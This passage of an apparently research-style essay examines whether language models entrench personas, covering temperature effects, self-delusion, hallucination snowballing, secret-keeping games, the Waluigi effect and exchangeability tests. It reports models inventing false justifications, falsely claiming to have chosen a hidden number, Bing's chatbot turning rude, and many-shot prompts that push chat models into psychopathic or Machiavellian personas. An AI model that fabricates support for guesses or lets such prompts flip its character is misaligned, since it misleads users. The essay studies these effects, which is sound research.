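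The same thing would happen with a prompt that introduces a pirate without saying whether he is cheerful or gloomy. If 70% of such pirates in the training text are cheerful, about 70% of the generated ones will be, and each will mostly stay as he began. The model needs no preference for consistency to produce this, and on average its runs don't drift towards either temperament. If authors can change partway through the training texts, generated runs would change author equally often and never settle permanently on one.

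Someone who watched a single run would see the belief in A climb from 0.6 to 0.99 and stay there, and might take this for entrenchment. To tell the difference, a tester has to generate many runs from the same starting point. If 80% of them settled on A, something other than ideal prediction would be at work. (Researchers have measured violations of the martingale property in real models.)

### What a low temperature does

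The balance depends on sampling at temperature 1. At any other temperature T, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 it squares them, and Yes comes up with probability 0.56² / (0.56² + 0.44²), or 62%. But the predictor updates on each Yes as if it had been sampled with probability 56%. The average belief in A rises to 0.634 after one answer, and the bias grows with further answers.

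| Temperature | First answer is Yes | Average belief in A after one answer | Long runs that settle on A | Share of Yes in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0.583 | 56% | 67% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.600 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.634 | 65% | 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.857 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, every run settles on A and contains only Yes answers, which is far more uniform than anything A would write. At temperature 0.5, runs that settle on B also become more uniform, and 94% of their answers are No.

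A low temperature can thus look like a drive to be consistent in two ways. It makes the text settle on the more common persona more often than that persona's prior probability, and it exaggerates whichever persona the text settles on. Both effects come from the temperature, since the model's probabilities are correct throughout this example. Many experiments on consistency use a low temperature, often 0, because it makes results easier to reproduce. These experiments can't show whether a model has its own drive to keep a persona consistent unless they rule out the effect of temperature.

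### Self-delusion

The martingale property applies to text that a model generates from start to finish. In a conversation or task, some of the text comes from other sources, such as a user or the result of an action, and a model that treats its own words as evidence can then draw wrong conclusions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion and explain it with a small game.

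One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. As a predictor, the model does as well as anyone could. It gives each box a one-half probability of being opened, and once it reads that the expert opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

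When the model plays the game itself, the program draws a box from the model's probabilities, say box 1, and the model reads this choice in its context. In the records, the opened box always held the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. But the true chance is one half, because the program chose the box at random.

Ortega and colleagues trace the mistake to the difference between conditioning and intervening. To condition on a choice is to consider the cases in which an expert made that choice. To intervene is to consider what would follow if something unrelated to the prize's position had forced the choice, which statisticians write as do(choice). For a hidden arrangement θ, an action a and an outcome o, the two calculations are

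conditioning: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

intervening: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They differ only in the factor p(a | θ), the evidence that an expert's choice provides. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should leave this factor out for its own actions and learn only from what happens afterwards.

They simulated a longer game with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. When the simulated player conditioned on its own actions, it found the best arm in one of three twenty-round runs and mostly played a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of the twenty rounds paid out. When the player treated its actions as interventions, it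 had mostly settled on the best arm by the last five rounds in all three runs.

Losing did not put the player off because each losing pull doubled the odds that it had found the best arm. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm over any other by six, while a failure to pay out divides them by only three. Whether to call this carry-over or entrenchment depends on whether the player's own actions count as evidence. The calculation would be correct if an expert had chosen them, but they came from a random draw, so the player is sticking to its choice far more than the evidence warrants.

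Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning gives the right answer if the action comes first and causes the hidden state. A fictional persona is arguably such a case, so the same criticism may not apply to it. Nothing settles whether the pirate is gloomy until the text does, so the model can't be wrong when it infers from its own first paragraph that he is. Problems arise when the text concerns something outside itself. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. The chatbot's text can't change what is on the menu. Similarly, a model that has begun to write like a doctor may infer that the author knows the right dose, and then state one more confidently than its knowledge supports.

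*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A model without information about who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". When it predicts the next token, its context already contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In human text, such a statement usually comes from somebody who has looked it up, so text that builds on the guess becomes a better prediction. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the prediction is already correct for the text the model was trained on.

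Further training on a model's own attempts can reduce its false confidence. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the other five varied. A small transformer learned from records of experts who knew the whole code. When it played, it tended to predict that the lock was open after flipping the last switches, because the experts always got them right. The researchers measured this false confidence as the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock was open. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own games, with the failures labeled as failures. The model's accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training taught it that its own moves were often guesses but didn't teach it the code.

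Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake about the author's identity, which is more relevant to personas. In a three-round card game, a player who plays diamonds every time always wins, a player who opens with a heart wins half the time regardless of later cards, and everyone else loses. The researchers train a model on players who choose at random, then ask it to play like a winner. It opens with a heart two times out of three, because a random player who opens with a diamond usually plays a different suit later and loses. The model itself would keep playing diamonds, since from the second round on it would imitate players who went on to win, but it picks its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It suggests that a pure predictor chooses each token without taking its own future behaviour into account,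 which a consistency goal would seem to require it to do.

### Errors that lead to more errors

These are toy cases, but large models also build on their own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models could not reliably work out such answers in one step, yet they began with Yes or No more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%.

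The models followed each wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime, then falsely claimed that it equals 13 × 745. The researchers then opened a new session and asked the model about the false claim alone, in this case whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models usually had the knowledge to avoid the false justification. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference, which suggests that greedy sampling did not cause the errors.

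Zhang and colleagues attribute the false claims to training on text that stays consistent with its context, which fits the account of self-delusion well. People who write "No, it is not prime" have usually found a factor, so a factor is the likely continuation. But the model's "No" was a guess, and no factor existed. On this reading, the model continues the text as a typical author would, and no special attachment to its own answer is needed to explain the false claims. The experiment can't rule out such an attachment, though, because the separate question both removes the "No" and directly tells the model to check a claim.

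Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, an early error in its reasoning led to further errors about 95% of the time. Moving the answer to the end therefore gives the model fewer chances to commit to an answer too early, but it doesn't change what happens after a mistake.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds the pattern in longer factual writing by examining Qwen3 models' answers claim by claim. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest (8 billion), it was 2.85 times as likely. Part of this reflects the topic, since a model that knows nothing about a subject will get many things wrong in a row. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, where the model knew at least something,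 the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. Even in those answers, some parts of a topic are harder than others, so neighbouring errors may both come from that difficulty rather than one causing the other.

To show that earlier errors cause later ones, a researcher has to change the errors and leave everything else alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) did this with a running sum. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to the total so far. The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and checked the model's answer at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

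Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, so length alone also lowered their accuracy. Length had almost no effect on the largest models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. In another test, showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the decline, as one would expect if old mistakes were causing it.

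Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards a "personality that makes errors", as carry-over predicts. A hundred turns with many wrong sums are good evidence of somebody who is bad at sums. But nobody has calculated the posterior for this task, so it is hard to say how much worse the next answer should be, and the result does not separate carry-over from entrenchment. It does support premise 5 in one respect, because the researchers wrote the wrong totals and the models continued the pattern as though the errors were their own.

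Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that fresh reasoning at each turn may reduce the influence of the history. They read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models that wrote out intermediate steps still self-conditioned, so extra text before the answer is not enough to prevent it.

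It is less clear whether the same thing happens in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed runs by AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. They judged that about 20% of failures on a benchmark of general assistant tasks resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on one set in a simulated household. The researchers warn that these judgments are subjective, and something else may cause an agent to repeat a useless search.

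### Choices that are never written down

If a model's commitments come only from the text, it should not be committed to anything the text leaves open. For example, the chatbot in the game of twenty questions had never chosen an object. Several research groups have since used such games to measure this.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot keep to an arbitrary secret word while the conversation still fits more than one word. If two words fit everything said so far, some next guess would require different replies for each. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the host must reply with the same probabilities, and these can't be right for both. The proof assumes that the secret could be any of the words, so it doesn't apply to a host that always chose "apple", which could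 work out its secret again at every turn without storing it. A model's weights can likewise let it work out the Assistant persona again at every turn.

In the experiment, a model acted as the host in Hangman or as a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of five others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The candidates included the revealed secret, and all fitted the conversation so far. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and denied the rest. The researchers tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games per model and task. The models passed 2% to 12% of the Hangman games and 2% to 26% of the medical ones.

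By a rough calculation, an ideal predictor that considered the five candidates equally likely and answered each branch independently at temperature 1 would confirm the revealed secret and deny the other four with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. So the low scores are about what one would expect from a good predictor with no secret. Baldelli and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, at which this predictor would nearly always answer "no", since each candidate is unlikely on its own. The smaller GPT-OSS model did often deny every candidate, including the one it revealed in another branch. But in Hangman the larger one often confirmed several words, which is hard to reconcile with ideal prediction because at most one word can have a probability above one half.

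When the researchers let the models keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, the pass rate in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%. In the medical game, it rose to between 54% and 82% for three of the models, but only to 16% for the smaller Qwen3. A short private note that the model updated every turn worked about as well in many cases. Once the secret is written down, the model can stay consistent with it as it does with other text in its context.

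In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's secret choice through a whole guessing game. The model chose one of ten numbers in secret and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o named a different number than it had the turn before in 43% of turns, and it did so at least once in every game. Yet a second model that checked the games for logical contradictions found none in GPT-4o's public answers. When the game used animals and other things instead of numbers, GPT-4o changed its choice in 23% of turns, again with no contradictions.

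GPT-4o thus looks much like an ideal predictor here, since its answers are consistent with all of the text but not with anything outside it. DeepSeek-v3.1 fits less well, because it contradicted its own visible answers in 81% of number games. Training a Qwen model to keep naming the same number cut its rate of switching numbers from 37% to 14%, but its visible answers still contained a contradiction in every game. Staying with a hidden choice and avoiding contradictions appear to be separate skills.

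An ordinary game of twenty questions would not reveal whether the model had chosen a word. In the version used by *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a collection of tests for conversational reasoning, the model loses as soon as an answer contradicts the earlier ones. A model that never chose a word could still win by keeping track of which words remained possible. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) adds that a chatbot makes a false statement about itself if it announces that it has picked a number when none exists anywhere in the system. Self-delusion could make this worse, because a person who writes "I have picked a number" has normally done so, and a good predictor would continue the text as if a number had been picked.

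This means that a persona's traits are not settled until the text states them. If a user asks the pirate on page ten where he was born, the answer will fit the first nine pages, but another sample might have given a different one. That birthplace is then part of the text that the model's later output can be consistent with.

### The Waluigi effect

A character may also hide a trait on purpose, and according to one well-known argument, this makes good personas unstable. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 online essay named after the rival of Nintendo's hero Luigi, claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. One reason it gives is that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Another is that a detailed description of a character also describes his opposite, except that the traits are reversed. In the essay's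 example, Bob says he hates croissants. He may mean it, or he may be a character who secretly loves them, in a story about a breakfast tyranny.

The essay also makes the stronger, tentative conjecture that a conversation will eventually turn the good character into the bad one and will not turn him back. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, separates this claim from the effect itself and names it the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture. The argument is that a single bad line permanently rules out a truly good character, who would never behave badly, while good behaviour never rules out a bad character, who could be pretending. Since there is some chance of a bad line at every turn, the essay concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the bad character.

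The martingale property shows why the last step is wrong. A small chance at every turn adds up to certainty only if it does not shrink too fast. In the earlier example, 5% of the courteous letter writers are swindlers, who have a 10% chance of exposing themselves in any letter. A model that generates such letters has a 0.5% chance of exposing a swindler in the first one. After ten courteous letters, the chance in the next letter falls to 0.18%, and after fifty, to about 0.003%. The total chance of exposure is 5%, the share of swindlers at the start, so the other 95% of runs stay honest however long they continue.

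The result does not depend on these numbers. If a belief starts at p, the share of runs in which it ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q. If the share were larger, stopping each run when it first reached q would leave an average belief above p, which would violate the martingale property. A model that starts with a 5% belief in a hidden villain will therefore reach 90% in at most 5.6% of runs, if it generates all the text itself at temperature 1 and updates correctly. At a lower temperature, the model produces unlikely lines less often, so these flips also become rarer.

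The essay is right that, within a single run, confidence that the writer is honest builds slowly and one letter can destroy it. But it overstates its case in claiming that no behaviour is both likely from the good character and very unlikely from the bad one. That is true of one courteous letter, but a hundred in a row are certain from an honest writer and have a probability of about 0.003% from a swindler. A swindler who never gives himself away would also write a hundred courteous letters, but then the conversation would never switch to the bad character either.

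A flip is permanent only if a good character would never produce a bad line. Suppose an honest writer sends one compromising letter in a thousand, perhaps as a joke. If such a letter arrives after ten courteous ones, the probability that the writer is a swindler jumps from about 2% to 65%. Twenty more courteous letters bring it down to 19%. Recovery is therefore possible but slow, and its speed depends on how often good characters in the training text appear to turn bad and then prove to be good.

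Real conversations differ from these conditions in ways that could favour the conjecture. A model can use only a limited amount of text. If the letter writer's model could use only the last ten letters, the probability it assigns to a swindler would never fall below about 1.8%. The chance of exposure would then stay at about 0.18% per letter, and about 84% of runs would contain at least one exposure within a thousand letters. The change would last only if the exposed swindler kept writing openly, because the revealing letter would eventually drop out of the last ten.

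Users' messages can change the persona more than the model's own output can. The model does not sample those messages, so the martingale property doesn't limit their effect. A user who writes as a fellow rebel, or who provokes the chatbot for an hour, supplies evidence for a different character. The essay's observations come from a list of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and, according to the essay, never became polite again. Users wrote part of every conversation, and the list contained only cases of bad behavior, so it can't show how often a good persona turns bad or whether a chatbot left to continue alone would return to its earlier manner.

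## Whether real models update as Bayesian inference requires

Premise 4 says that trained networks come close to the best possible prediction. Small networks trained on artificial data often do, as the experiments with coins showed. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) checked such networks' beliefs about the source as well as their predictions. They trained a small transformer on sequences of zeros and ones. Each sequence had its own fixed probability of a one, and every probability was equally common. They then gave the network 32 digits, five of them ones, let it generate many long continuations, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. Each continuation from an ideal predictor settles on one source, so the spread of these shares reveals the posterior. The network's posterior closely matched the exact posterior, and the same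 method recovered the prior when the prompt was empty.

On one task, however, the network's beliefs on unfamiliar prompts matched neither of the Bayesian calculations Aswadi and colleagues tried, and they could not tell whether the mismatch came from the network or from their method. Networks trained on a large but limited set of sources also behaved as if other sources were possible, although predictions based only on the training sources would have had a lower loss.

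Nobody knows a large language model's prior, so nobody can calculate the correct posterior. Researchers therefore test for properties that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior.

### Exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. The answers of the two authors are an example, provided the author never changes: "Yes, No" and "No, Yes" both have a probability of 0.16. This symmetry is enough to derive the martingale property:

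P(second is Yes) = P(Yes, Yes) + P(No, Yes)

= P(Yes, Yes) + P(Yes, No) = P(first is Yes)

In numbers, 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56. The same swap works for any later answer and after any earlier text. So if a model generates the answers in between, its prediction for the hundredth answer must, on average, equal its prediction for the next one. A tester can check this version of the property from a model's output alone, because it concerns predictions rather than beliefs about authors.

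The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by picking a hidden source at random and then drawing every item independently from it. A model whose predictions are exchangeable therefore predicts as Bayesian inference would, whether or not it represents a source internally. If a model's predictions violate the martingale property, they cannot be exchangeable.

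Passing the test proves much less. Suppose a model predicts each coin flip by copying one of the earlier flips at random. After 35 heads in 50 flips, it gives heads a probability of 0.7. After one more sampled flip, its average prediction is

0.7 × 36/51 + 0.3 × 35/51 = 0.7

This copier satisfies the martingale property without any notion of a coin.

### The first direct test on large models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They put a set of data in the prompt, had the model generate more data of the same kind many times, and looked for systematic changes as generation continued. One check compared the averages of early and late items. The other tested whether each generated item influenced near and distant items equally. If the data are coin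 flips, for example, generating a head should make heads slightly more likely on every later flip, by the same amount on the next flip as on the twentieth. Falck and colleagues compared the results with the range that an exact Bayesian model produces.

| Data | Items in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 the main exception |
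| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

With coin flips, the property held over short stretches but failed over longer ones. With the other data, most models failed over short stretches too. Falck and colleagues also found that, as the prompt grew, uncertainty about a fair coin shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than Bayesian inference requires. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

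Some of the failures may come from small errors that accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that a model might have a slight chance of straying from the task at each step. If the chance is 1%, the model will stray in 22% of runs of 25 items and in 63% of runs of 100. This could explain the coin results, but it is less convincing for clear violations within 40 or 50 items. Post-training may also contribute, since the largest GPT-3 model did better on coins than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. If so, the results for the two newer models are weaker evidence about prediction alone.

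A Bayesian predictor can also fail this test if it doesn't assume that the source is permanent. In the earlier example where the other author has a 10% chance of taking over before each answer, an ideal predictor that has read 20 Yes answers gives the next Yes a probability of 0.72. For the answer ten places after that, the probability is only about 0.52, because the author may well have changed by then. The predictor's average forecast drifts even though its inference is perfect for that kind of text. A model trained on web pages might reasonably expect such changes, even in a list of coin flips. Failing the test therefore shows that a model doesn't treat the data as draws from one permanent source, but not that it makes no Bayesian inference. Failure also doesn't imply entrenchment, since a model that drifts from 70% heads towards 50% is losing the pattern in its prompt.

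Small violations of the martingale property occur even in networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) examined such networks. On average, their predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few generated items and then held steady, as the property requires.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a similar pattern in chat models answering multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the context. In their example from Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

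The drift also had a cost. On a test of common sense, the answers that Llama favoured over long runs were correct for 50% of the questions, compared with 78% when it answered each question once. The researchers then sampled five answers separately and put them in the prompt before the run began. This greatly reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. A model can thus settle into a steady pattern of answers that differs from its initial belief, and a few samples of that belief can keep it from doing so. (The prompt also contained a sample string of arbitrary letters, which might have influenced the early answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the models used it only as a guide to the layout.)

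### How much the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that large models are not exactly exchangeable. They argue that a violation of exchangeability matters only as much as it worsens predictions, and that on simple data it worsens them very little.

They trace the effect of order to positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position in the text. In one experiment, they left the weights of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged but restarted the position numbers at the beginning of every example, so the numbers no longer indicated which example came first. This made predictions vary about 21 times less with the order of the examples, but slightly raised the loss. When the task depended on which example came first, the same change raised the average loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

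Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers with and without positional encoding. Without it, reordering the examples changed the predictions by no more than rounding error. However, they had designed the networks' final stage to ignore order when no encoding was present, so this result is less informative than it looks. The experiment on Qwen is better evidence. It also shows that developers can't simply remove the encoding, because order carries meaning in ordinary text. For example, a pirate who slips in his first reply and then speaks perfectly for an hour is a different character from one who has just begun to slip.

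Chlon and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with exact Bayesian ones. After 256 zeros and ones, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per symbol for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. Most sensible methods give nearly the same prediction after that many symbols, so Chlon and colleagues also tested short prompts, where the methods differ more. For these, they added a comparison with a maximum-likelihood rule, which predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has appeared. After three heads and no tails, this rule gives heads a probability of 100%. Their Bayesian reference, which in effect starts with half a head and half a tail already counted, gives 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

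With four possible symbols, the smaller Qwen model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer by 3.3 bits after one example, 0.76 bits after four and 0.001 bits after 256. The maximum-likelihood rule makes the same predictions as copying an earlier symbol at random, so this is evidence against the simplest kind of copying. But any method that reserves some probability for unseen symbols would do better than that rule. These comparisons also average the model's predictions over different orders of the same examples, which removes much of the order effect.

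The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different text. Chlon and colleagues score predictions of sequences from a real source, while Falck and colleagues study sequences that the model generates itself. An extra loss of 0.02 bits per symbol, if it stayed constant, would add up to 2 bits over a hundred symbols. The model would then be a quarter as likely as the ideal predictor to produce a typical sequence from that predictor. During generation, each departure from the ideal predictions also enters the context and can influence what follows. A model may therefore be good at inferring who wrote a page and still drift when it writes the next ten pages itself.

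### Beliefs that strengthen themselves

For entrenchment, the important question is whether the drift favours what the model already believes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this in written reasoning. A model reasoned step by step about a yes-or-no question, and a second model, GPT-4o, read the steps and rated how probable a yes was after each one. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results:

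change in belief = M × belief before the change + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 will on average move 0.05 further upwards in the next step than a belief of 0.3. The martingale property requires a slope of zero, because a current belief should not predict the direction of its next change.

This is why a positive score would indicate a tendency beyond inference. After ten replies in pirate talk, carry-over correctly produces a strong belief that the character is a pirate, and that belief already accounts for the ten replies. If it then tends to grow just because it is strong, the model is treating the belief as new evidence, which is entrenchment.

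He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. The models forecast real events, gave opinions on disputed statements from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. The researchers ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions, and 0.103 for disputed statements.

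These figures apply to a single step of reasoning. If the same slope held for ten steps, a gap of 0.10 between two initial beliefs would widen to about 0.14 in forecasting and 0.27 on the disputed opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. In forecasting, larger scores correlated with less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

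Most of the models that He and colleagues tested ran at a temperature of 0.1, which complicates the result. In the example of the two authors, one answer sampled at this temperature raises even an ideal predictor's average belief in A from 0.60 to 0.81. But Gemini ran at temperature 1, and all nine of its scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive, eight of them significantly, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

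The ratings also depend on the judge. GPT-4o was told to give its own estimate as an independent observer, so if it responded too slowly to the first few arguments, that alone could produce a positive score. He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. A positive score is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but all the judges might respond too slowly in the same way.

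Even if the effect is real, it may not come from bad inference about the author. People who write out their reasoning often argue towards a conclusion they favoured from the start, and a good predictor of such writers would produce text in which confidence grows. The martingale property constrains the predictor's beliefs about who is writing, but not the beliefs that the character expresses. Calculating the same score for human reasoning on the same questions would help to distinguish bad inference from accurate prediction of human writers. If the models scored higher than people, they would be entrenching more than the human writers they learned from. Post-training could still be the cause, since all six models had been through it.

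### Copying without an author

A simpler explanation of consistency is that models repeat patterns in their context without inferring anything about an author. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. One earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the sentence's tokens, and further repetitions raised the average probability until it reached a ceiling. This effect, which they call self-reinforcement, was strongest for sentences to which the model already assigned high probability, which are also the sentences it tends to generate at a low temperature.

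Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the effect in much larger models. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a string of random tokens ten times also greatly raised its probability, even though such a string reveals little about its author beyond a tendency to repeat. Speech models show the effect too. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations with two speech models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

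Some of this copying is good prediction. Yan and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. But Xu and colleagues report that only about 0.02% of the sentences in their training text repeat the one before. That figure doesn't show how often a sentence that has already appeared three times in a row appears a fourth time, as it might in a refrain. Without that rate, it is hard to say how much of the self-reinforcement is entrenchment.

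Induction heads are a plausible mechanism for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) identifies them in all eight small open models it examined. Disabling the strongest one significantly impaired copying in three of the models but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family. Disabling a different component in the same layer did as much damage or more, so induction heads are only part of the mechanism.

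*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models need copying to learn from context. The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. To reduce one model's incentive to copy, they excluded from its loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of the text. This model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random strings. They then gave both models five examples of a task whose answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital.

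Across 34 such tasks, the model with less incentive to copy answered 19.5% correctly and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, however, the right answer to the test question also appeared as an answer in the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the model with less incentive to copy scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so much of its apparent skill had come from copying answers. The experiment shows that a model can identify a task from examples without being good at copying. However, it did not test personas, and accuracy was low throughout.

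The same distinction suggests how to test a persona. A model that only copies can repeat the pirate's "arr" and "matey", but copying can't supply a distrust of the navy that he has never mentioned. A model that infers an author can add that distrust, because pirates in its training text tend to distrust the navy. In the Alpaca experiment, truthful answers in the prompt made the model more truthful on unrelated questions. This fits inference better than copying, although the model may have used the shortcut of answering "no".

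The earlier test in which the user asks the pirate for one answer in plain English also distinguishes copying from inference. Copying predicts that later replies will shift as much as they would after an unexplained slip, because the context contains just as much plain English. Inference predicts almost no shift. Another test uses quoted speech, such as a customs officer reading a page of a pirate's letters aloud in court. A model that copies would be likely to give the officer's next remark a pirate accent, while a model that keeps track of who is speaking would not.

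## How examples in the prompt change the persona

A prompt can contain much more evidence about a persona than a single slip provides. Researchers have filled prompts with dozens of examples, called shots, in which an assistant answers as another character would, and then measured how the model answers the next question.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with five sets of 1,000 questions, one set for each of five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The prompt contained up to 128 questions with the character's answers, laid out as earlier turns of the conversation, followed by a new question. The character's answer is "yes"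 to only half of the questions, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

The researchers tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 100 random series of examples at each length. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the model, so the sampling temperature did not affect the results. The first few examples typically changed the answers only slightly. With more examples, the probability of the character's answer rose steeply and then levelled off near 100%.

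### The belief-dynamics model

Bayes' rule explains this S-shaped curve most simply when it is written in terms of odds. Let c be the character and c′ everything else the model might be. The odds of c after the examples are its odds beforehand multiplied by how much better c explains the examples than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds after the examples = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(examples | c) / P(examples | c′)]

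The first term on the right is the prior, which comes from the model's weights, and the second is the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues replace the prior with a constant b and the evidence with a simple function of the number of examples, N:

log odds = b + γ N^(1−α)

The number γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly its growth slows. The corresponding probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). This function is nearly flat when the log odds are far below zero, steepest at zero, and nearly flat again far above it. Chat models rarely answer like psychopaths, so b is negative and the curve starts near the bottom. The character becomes more likely than not at

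N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For illustration, let b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The evidence is then the square root of the number of examples, and the switch comes at 25 examples. The last column of the table shows a model in which every example adds 0.2 to the evidence, so it also switches at 25 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Character's answer, if evidence grows as √N | Character's answer, if every example adds 0.2 |
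|---|---|---|
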